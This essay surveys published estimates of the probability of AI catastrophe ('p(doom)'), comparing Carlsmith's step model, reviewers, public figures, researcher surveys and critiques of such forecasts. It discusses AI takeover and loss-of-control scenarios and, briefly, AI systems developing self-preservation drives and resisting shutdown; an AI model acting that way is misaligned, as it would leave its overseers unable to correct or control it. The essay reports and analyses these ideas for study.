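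The spread matters more to someone who can investigate first. The one very dangerous combination accounts for nearly three quarters of the mean, so a passenger who could identify and avoid that aircraft would remove most of the risk. Bates therefore recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. On this analysis, the most useful question is whether people could stop an AI that already had considerable resources. Self-described experts put the chance that people would fail at about three in four, while the other respondents put it at roughly even.

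The 1.6% is harder to defend as a probability to act on. One reader questioned Bates's use of the geometric mean of the odds to average over possible worlds. This method gives dangerous worlds much less influence than an ordinary mean does. For the eight combinations, it gives about 3% instead of 12.5%, so a passenger who relied on the 3% would underestimate the danger fourfold.

The finding that we probably live in a low-risk world also depends on how the steps are related. If one underlying fact made all three steps likely or all three unlikely, the overall probability would be either 72.9% or 0.1%, with a mean of 36.5%. We would then be as likely to live in the dangerous world as in the safe one. Bates acknowledges that such striking results hold only under quite specific assumptions about the model's structure.

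It is also somewhat unclear what the range for each step describes. Carlsmith says he dislikes assigning subjective probabilities to subjective probabilities. "Either 10% or 90%" could be read as a guess about what a person would conclude after a long investigation, but then two people could give different ranges only because they have different investigations in mind.

### What the reviewers disagreed about

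Open Philanthropy invited outsiders to review Carlsmith's report and give their own estimates. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% (David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, 21 of whom wrote reviews. The table compares Carlsmith's answers with some of these, including those of the philosopher David Wallace and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023, after they had discussed the questions as a team.

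| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower­ment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
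| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo give overall estimates that differ by a factor of about three million, but they give nearly the same probability that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070, and exactly the same probability that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Most of the gap comes from alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's figure is 750 times Thorstad's, and disempowerment, where it is 190 times as high. Debating the pace of AI progress would therefore do little to bring their estimates closer together.

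The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty. But their overall estimate was lower because they expected people to contain the damage, and because they doubted that a permanent loss of power would necessarily be a catastrophe. Another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave one reason for that doubt: the values of the AI systems in charge might differ only subtly from ours, or even be better. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that the superforecasters had changed his view only somewhat, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and their record is less proven on questions that take decades to answer.

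Wallace's overall estimate is less than half of Carlsmith's, but nearly all of his optimism is about when people will be able to build APS systems. If both men learned tomorrow that people could build them, and changed none of their other estimates, Carlsmith's overall estimate would rise to about 8% and Wallace's to about 17%. (Wallace gave no figure for catastrophe, so this calculation treats any permanent disempowerment as one.)

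Splitting the estimate into steps helps reviewers find where they disagree, but it doesn't give them the evidence to settle the disagreement. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that experts often fall back on their best guesses. This applies to the probability of a single step as much as to the total.

Carlsmith and Soares identified a fairly precise disagreement about whether a serious accident with AI would frighten people into acting. Soares expects few warning accidents, because he thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage will usually be close to being able to kill everyone. He also expects people to waste any warning they get. He points to Covid-19, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, after which he saw no prospect of a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but answered with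 Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters to which societies reacted strongly. He thinks that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, governments might ban the research and even threaten to bomb each other's data centres. Both men had to judge for themselves how closely an AI disaster would resemble the precedents they cited.

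## How did well-known people arrive at their figures, and do they reason from the paperclip scenario?

Carlsmith published his reasons for each of his six probabilities, but most people whose figures are widely reported gave them in an interview or a social-media post, with at most a sentence or two of explanation. The table lists ten of them by date. A dash marks a detail missing from the remark as the press usually quotes it.

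| Person | Figure | Date | Event | Deadline and condition | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Within a century | Judgement, starting from expert opinion on when powerful AI will arrive |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI scientist | About 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Human-level AI within a decade | Several probabilities combined |
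| Yann LeCun, AI scientist | Below 0.01% | April 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | – | Less likely than an asteroid strike |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | Above 50%, reported as 10–20% | June 2024 | Existential catastrophe from AI | – | Own impression, then adjusted for other people's views |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | – | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, researcher | Near certainty, often given as above 95% | 2025 | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods | Argument that training can't fix a system's goals |
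| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | Quoted in 2026 | AI catastrophe | – | – |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Self-improving AI, and no plan to align superintelligence |
| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | 0% | September 2026 | AI destroys the world | By 2030 | Predictions of doom aren't scientific |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute | 50% | October 2026 | AI catastrophe | If someone builds superintelligence | His own uncertainty |

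Hardly any two rows in the table are estimates of the same risk. Irving's 50% assumes that superintelligence exists, so it can't be compared directly with Hubinger's 10%. Someone who agreed with Irving, and saw a 20% chance that superintelligence would be built and its outcome settled within ten years, would put the risk for the decade at 10% (0.5 × 0.2). Amodei's 25%, which he gave to Axios, could cover anything from extinction to a very bad century.

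Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts estimates by the reasoning behind them instead of by size. Its groups range from people who think external controls will be enough to contain AI to people who think nobody can solve alignment. This grouping shows more clearly what they disagree about, because it separates people who expect AI to be weak from those who expect it to be strong but manageable.

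### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton gave his two figures in a question-and-answer session at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The higher one is his own conclusion from the arguments, which forecasters call an independent impression. The lower one is his all-things-considered view, which takes into account that other well-informed people think the danger is smaller.

He didn't describe a formula, but a weighted average shows how far he moved. Suppose his own impression is 50% and he takes everybody else's to be 5%, the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. To end up at 15%, the middle of his range, he would need to give his own impression a weight *w* such that

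$$0.5w + 0.05(1-w) = 0.15$$

which makes *w* about 0.22. A Nobel laureate who has worked on neural networks for decades would then be giving his own judgement less than a quarter of the weight.

Hinton doesn't claim that either number is precise. He has said on CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he calls his 10–20% a gut feeling. In October 2026 he told the Guardian that he wasn't predicting anything, but wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. (DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reports the interview in Chinese.) Either 10% or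 20% is high enough for that warning, but the twofold difference matters to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

Hinton's estimate of when the danger will arrive has changed more than his estimate of its probability. According to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese report on another interview, he said he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. He first gave a figure of about 10% in 2023. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years would be about 0.35% a year, and over ten years it would be about 1% a year. The yearly risk can therefore triple while the overall figure stays the same. But in the October interview he again applied his 10–20% to the next few decades, so it isn't clear which period he has in mind.

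### Bengio's multiplication and Ord's starting point

Bengio's figure is closer to a calculation. In 2023 he gave about a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI, or humans themselves, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. These multiply to more than

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

which is higher than the "around, like, 20 per cent" he reported. He had used several inputs, so there was presumably at least one more, such as the chance that an attack succeeds. With exactly 50% for each of the other two, that input would have to be 80%.

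His second step combines two dangers that call for different precautions. An AI with its own aims might turn against people, or a person might use an obedient AI to attack others. Bengio's 20% doesn't show how much of the risk he assigned to each. He raised both again in March 2026, when he told Canada's House of Commons that nobody should release models that people could use against us or that might escape our control, as International Business Times Australia reports.

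In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years. He started from experts' view that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at nearly everything within the century. His estimate therefore implies about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if they do (0.1 divided by 0.5). That 20% was his own judgement and was not based on data. He warned that any of the book's risk estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%.

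Ord's figure matches Hubinger's only by coincidence. Hubinger's is the probability that everyone dies, whereas Ord's also includes catastrophes that people survive and covers a period ten times as long.

### When experts adjust to one another

Hinton was probably right to take other people's views into account, since anyone who disagrees with equally informed colleagues has some reason to doubt their own view. But it is a mistake to treat figures adjusted in this way as separate pieces of evidence.

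Suppose ten experts study the danger separately. The most famous of them arrives at 50% and the other nine arrive at 5%, so the average is 9.5%. Then each of the nine, out of respect, moves halfway towards the famous colleague, to 27.5%. The average of the figures they now report is

$$\frac{50 + 9 \times 27.5}{10} = 29.75$$

or about 30%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. The famous expert's first impression now has 55% of the weight in the average instead of 10%. The ten reports are also closer together than the ten impressions, so a newspaper could describe as an emerging consensus what is mostly one person's opinion.

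Deference can lower an average in the same way, as it lowered Hinton's figure. The estimates also aren't independent. Ord used expert opinion on when powerful AI would arrive, Hinton allowed for the opinions of people around him, and AI researchers who fill in surveys have heard of Hinton. Combining Ord's figure, Hinton's and the surveys therefore counts some of the same judgements two or three times.

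The remedy is to ask people for their own impressions and combine those before anyone adjusts to other people's views. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament, where participants made their first forecasts alone. Most of the people in the table have reported a single figure without saying whether they had adjusted it for other people's views.

### The warning of September 2026

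On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, answered publicly that Coxon was right. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger's estimate of ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

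Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time senior people who still worked at the company endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Samuel Marks, another of Anthropic's team leaders, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

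On 9 September the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he, too, put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10%, perhaps within ten years. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one. He also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%.

The presenter had just put Hubinger's 10% figure to him, and he accepted it as reasonable. Many news reports treated this as a second expert arriving at 10%, but someone asked whether 5% or 15% was reasonable might well have said yes to either. His answer is good evidence that he doesn't think Hubinger's estimate is absurd, but weak evidence that he would have chosen 10% himself for the same ten-year period.

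Coxon, Hubinger and Marks can't be counted as three independent opinions either, because they worked at the same company and had presumably heard the same arguments. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* quotes Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA and builds large machine-learning systems. He thinks at least a large minority at Anthropic hold such views, fewer people at OpenAI do, and the views aren't common at other laboratories. This is only his impression, but if he is right, a reader's sense of what "the people building AI" believe depends a good deal on which company those people work for.

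News coverage also confused the deadlines within days. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, which is about four years away, while Hubinger's figure covered the next decade, until 2036. 凤凰网科技 attributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon. A summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gave the period for the 10% as "this decade", although the article itself gave it correctly.

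Huang's 0% was for extinction by 2030, the date Coxon gave. A person could agree with him about 2030 and with Hubinger about 2036 if nearly all the danger came after 2030. But Huang also objects to Hinton's estimate. In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), he says that a prediction doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it. That is true, but it applies to 0% as much as to 10%. Hinton made roughly this point in reply, saying that nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed.

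Other sceptics gave reasons that are easier to assess. Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell and LeCun doubt that today's neural networks are evidence that uncontrollable superintelligence is close. The Los Angeles Times reports two further arguments from optimists. People usually notice a problem and fix it, as they did with the Y2K computer bug, and even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and run things in the physical world, which would give them a chance to stop it. The second argument is good against an attack in the next few years but weaker over a century, because companies are trying hard to build capable robots.

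### Who gains from a high or a low figure?

When Hubinger wrote his post, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of up to $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that she was shocked by the warnings but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The investor Michael Burry suspected that companies wanted to raise their valuations by making AI sound powerful, or needed an excuse for slower progress. Others suspect that the largest companies want regulation that would keep new competitors out.

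These explanations don't fit Coxon well. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for only about four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. His colleagues who stayed can't make the same defence, but it would be odd for a safety lead to advertise his employer by announcing that it has no plan to control its future product. The share sale also can't explain the figures from Ord, Hinton and Bengio, who gave them years earlier, though it may help explain why the press was so interested in Hubinger's.

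The people who give low figures also have interests. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, and took in $96.2 billion in one quarter of 2026. Hinton told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that Huang had a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. Huang replies that Nvidia would lose value if AI were not used safely. He has also suggested that those who warn of extreme danger may have political goals or want attention, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*.

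444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports from another of Hinton's Guardian interviews that he believes Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but don't care because they want the money. Hinton doesn't consider himself a doomer, and still thinks AI could bring humanity a bright future.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a figure wrong, but estimates from people who sell neither chips nor AI models offer a useful comparison. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 0.1% by 2030 and 0.88% by 2050. The median for the date Huang chose is close to his zero. It is far below Hubinger's estimate, even though the superforecasters were considering a less severe event and a much longer period. They answered before the July break-in at Hugging Face,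 which may have changed some minds. Still, on this comparison, the higher figures most need supporting arguments.

### What are they afraid of?

Yudkowsky helped create the paperclip story, and his argument is the closest to it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares argue that AI won't stop at human ability, and that the goals people specify in training won't be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Engineers grow modern systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can't inspect what a system is planning. This is the later, "squiggle" version of the thought experiment, in which nobody chose the fatal aim. Yudkowsky's figure is so high because he thinks catastrophe is the normal result of building superintelligence with current methods.

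Hubinger and Marks have a more practical version of the same worry. Hubinger considers current models a low risk but fears superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, which he says is happening faster than Anthropic expected. Marks says present techniques only "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and describes the industry's tentative plan as building an AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*). Their estimates depend on how soon superintelligence arrives and whether anyone will have learned to control it by then, not on what it would want.

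Coxon argues without a scenario, comparing superintelligence to an alien mind that we don't understand. He finds this "pretty terrifying even without any concrete scenario", as quoted in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but not knowing what a mind would do isn't enough to determine whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%.

Hinton also talks about alien beings, and his reasoning starts from the fact that we have never made anything cleverer than ourselves. He thinks such a being could find countless ways to get rid of us "if it wanted to", from computer viruses to biological ones, and that we therefore have to design it not to want to. His model is a mother protecting her child, where the more capable one looks after the weaker (International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*). Nobody has shown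 how to build such an attachment into a machine, but the comparison shows that he sees danger in any AI whose aims don't include enough concern for people. His argument doesn't require the AI to have only one aim, as the paperclip scenario does.

### What other researchers believe

Interviews with famous people are a poor guide to what most AI researchers think. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with experience in AI how familiar they were with AI safety ideas and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. He had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Roughly one in eleven were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

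Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that fears of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect it to develop drives to preserve itself, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

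The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both (77 + 43 − 100). These views are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

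Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the results.) Of those who knew the term, 29% agreed that AI will be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be part of it, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23 squared).

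The survey also included a small experiment that counts against Field's explanation. He gave each participant one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much, and the differences weren't statistically significant. If sceptics simply hadn't met the arguments, a clear statement by a leading computer scientist should have changed a few minds. However, a five-minute text may be too short, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

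The most telling result for the paperclip scenario is that 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although 63% barely knew the term. Many researchers have evidently reached that conclusion without knowing the theory behind it. They may have got it from films, from news about AI models that resist being shut down, or by working it out for themselves, but the survey had no question about this.

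### Catastrophe without a maximiser

People could also cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI that has no harmful aims of its own. A terrorist could use an obedient system to design a virus, or a government could use one to cripple another country's power supply. In these cases a person supplies the goal, so the danger doesn't depend on whether intelligence and values are independent, or whether most goals lead to power-seeking. Better alignment would help only if the system learned to refuse such requests. But misuse is more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone, because few attackers want to die with their victims and a weapon would have to reach nearly every community on Earth.

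*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that involves no attack. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and taxes. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, employers have good reason to switch, and those that refuse may lose to competitors that don't. People then gradually lose their bargaining power. The losses reinforce each other, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby a government that no longer needs the workers' taxes. By the time most people object, they may have no means left to reverse the change.

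David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, made a similar point to the Los Angeles Times during the September debate, saying that people were handing AI more and more power as it automated the economy. When Field asked respondents for the main misconception about catastrophic risk, one wrote that people expect catastrophe to come from rogue AI when it may come from slow damage to society.

One fair objection is that a slow change gives voters time to notice and pass laws while they still have influence. Another is that people who own shares in AI companies could keep some of their power without working. It is also unclear whether anyone would die. Gradual disempowerment is an existential catastrophe if it can't be undone, so it belongs in Ord's figure and perhaps in Amodei's, but it isn't extinction and contributes little to Hubinger's. How much these routes add to a figure therefore depends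 on how broadly the speaker defines doom. For instance, slightly more than half of Christiano's broadest estimate of 46% came from outcomes other than an AI takeover.

### How much rests on the paperclips?

None of the explanations above mentions paperclips, but the people who gave them could still be relying on the argument that the paperclip story made famous. One way to find out is to ask which discoveries would change their figures.

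If researchers proved that no AI will ever pursue a single goal to the exclusion of everything else, the literal paperclip maximiser would be impossible. Hinton would still have little reason to lower his estimate, because an AI cleverer than humans could have a hundred goals, none of which includes us. Hubinger and Marks would still lack a way to control superintelligence. The part of Bengio's estimate that comes from human attackers would not change, and LeCun's and Huang's estimates would stay near zero, since theirs never depended on the scenario being plausible.

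If researchers instead proved that any system intelligent enough to take over would also come to care about people, Yudkowsky's near-certainty would collapse, and Hinton's and Hubinger's figures should fall a long way. Part of Bengio's would remain, because people could misuse systems below that level of intelligence, and gradual disempowerment could also begin with such systems.

Many of the high figures rest on the thought experiment's general claim that great intelligence doesn't bring concern for human beings with it. The AI's single-minded goal matters much less to these estimates. Neither idea explains why Hinton says 10–20% while Yudkowsky is nearly certain, since both men accept the general claim. They disagree about how likely people are to find a way to make AI care about us before it is too powerful to correct.

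## How much weight can a single number bear?

Hinton calls his own estimate a gut feeling. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think everybody's estimate is one, and that governments shouldn't base policy on any of them. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They republished it in 2026 because they found the latest estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

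Their concern is with governments using such estimates, because a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do. If a government bans the open release of AI models, for example, a developer who loses money can reasonably ask why, and "forecasters put the risk at 10%" isn't an adequate answer unless the forecasters can explain the 10%. They don't object to forecasting in general, or to companies using such estimates for their own decisions.

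### Frequencies, theory and judgement

Most risk estimates rest on past frequencies. An insurer predicts a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The result might vary by 20% with the choice of drivers, which is tolerable for an insurer. For AI extinction, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps judge whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that the count would probably suggest a very low risk, but only from today's systems.

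A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers can calculate how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. This works because the same physics governs small and large impacts. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI. Carlsmith's six steps aren't such a theory either, because he had to judge the probability of each step himself.

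Without frequencies or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Even after months of debate, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%.

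All this seems right to me, but I find Narayanan and Kapoor less convincing on why the estimates are probably too high. They suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, which is plausible. But they also blame a common scoring rule that gives forecasters an infinite penalty if they assign an event zero probability and it happens. They think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the higher end of their range. Suppose a forecaster considers it equally likely that the risk is 0.01% or 10%. Her best answer under that rule is the mean, about 5%. Reporting 5% doesn't exaggerate the risk, because it's also the probability she should act on if she can't find out more, as the mean was for the passenger who had to board one of eight aircraft at random.

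### The case for a rough number

People who refuse to give a number still have to describe how likely something is. Scott Alexander argues in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that words do this badly. It's "very unlikely" that people will reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but Andromeda is much less likely because getting there would require entirely new physics. We could agree on a phrase for every degree of unlikelihood, but a percentage is simpler.

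Numbers can cause misunderstandings too. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word "optimist" only for a figure about a thousand times lower. Still, her number revealed a disagreement that nobody would have noticed if all three had called the risk "low".

Alexander also answers the complaint that we know too little about AI to give a probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that you suspect is biased if you have no idea which way. You know much more about the fair coin, but the probability describes only the balance between the outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask separately.

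That is a good defence of giving a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these numbers can bear hardly any weight. They say they largely agree with Alexander that an event that can happen only once can have a probability, but they object to using these particular estimates to justify restricting people's freedom.

Estimates can be useful because they change as news comes in. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, when one magazine's headline read that Moscow probably wouldn't move on Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34%. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single success that a defender of forecasting picked afterwards. The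 forecasters could also watch troops gather at a border, while forecasters of AI extinction have nothing as clear to watch.

Grace defends using the survey results on the grounds that governments can't avoid guessing. Letting companies develop AI as fast as they like relies on a guess about the harm, just as regulating them does. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. But she thinks the results are often better treated as a reason to study the danger urgently than as exact figures to act on.

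Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this kind of argument by placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a political principle and not a finding about the risk. Someone who fears a catastrophe could equally place the burden on the companies that want to build the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to *increase* existential risk, as a reader of their essay noticed. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how they can be confident about which policies would raise it. They promised to defend this claim in a later essay. For now, they recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader sensibly asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

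### What a track record can show

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate may still ask people to trust it because of past successes. Alexander cites Samotsvety, a team of well-calibrated forecasters. But nobody has such a record on extinction, and we would learn little about who was right even from many similar events.

Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance of happening by a certain date and another gives it 10%. The date passes safely. The first forecaster gave this result a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so it favours the lower estimate by

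$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1$$

to 1, which is almost no evidence at all. To favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, we would need enough safe results for 1.1, multiplied by itself once for each result, to reach 20. That takes 32 cases. They would also have to be comparable and independent, and humanity doesn't have 32 separate encounters with superintelligence to learn from. A disaster would be far more informative, as it would favour the higher estimate by 10 to 1 at once, but after an extinction nobody would be left to learn from it.

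Narayanan and Kapoor make a related point about ordinary forecasts by comparing two hypothetical forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under one common scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. Under another rule, each would need about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events.

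This goes too far, since their figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. About 1,000 of those questions would concern events with a true probability below 1%. The forecaster who never goes below 1% would expect ten of these events to happen, but only about five would, so a test made up entirely of such rare events would need only about 1,000 questions. Bigger exaggerations would show up with fewer questions. If one forecaster gives each event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, about 300 events that fail to happen would favour the lower estimates by 20 to 1.

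We could find out who exaggerates the chance of rare events such as bank failures, but it's much less clear that this would tell us whom to trust about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't take a prediction that aliens will land within a year any more seriously if it came from someone with an excellent record on elections. The 2022 tournament gives them some support, since participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks by 2100.

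Forecasts about AI itself should be more relevant. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* suggests that we shouldn't trust people who dismiss AI's progress as hype if it always surprises them. That seems fair, but a good record of predicting the speed of progress is mainly a reason to trust someone's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, and a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of what it will do. Experts and superforecasters now expect human-level AI at about the same time, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe still differ by a factor of two.

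### When a rough number is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments will take drastic action if they believe the risk is 1% when it is really 0.01%. But even a hundredfold error would not change some decisions.

Suppose a government can spend $100 billion on safety research and testing, and that this will cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever the risk is. There are about 8.2 billion people alive. If the risk is 1%, the expected number of lives saved is

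$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 8.2\text{ billion} = 8.2\text{ million}$$

at a cost of about $12,000 each. The table repeats the calculation for other risks, and for a programme that cuts the risk by only a thousandth.

| Risk of extinction | Cost per expected life saved if $100 billion cuts the risk by a tenth | Cost if it cuts the risk by a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,200 | $120,000 |
| 1% | $12,000 | $1.2 million |
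| 0.01% | $1.2 million | $120 million |
| One in a million | $120 million | $12 billion |

US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones, who uses this figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) to calculate what prevention is worth. At that value, a programme that cuts the risk by a tenth justifies spending $100 billion if the risk is at least about one in 80,000. The 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction by 2100 were far above that threshold, at 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, so a government could approve the programme without deciding which group to believe.

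The weak point of this calculation is the size of the cut in risk, which is also a guess. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and some research might increase it by making AI more capable. The cost per life depends on the risk multiplied by the size of the cut, so a hundredfold error in either affects the result equally. People often argue about p(doom), but hardly anyone gives a figure for how much a particular precaution would lower it. Even a programme that easily passes the $10 million test may not be the best use of the money, because something else might save more lives for the same amount.

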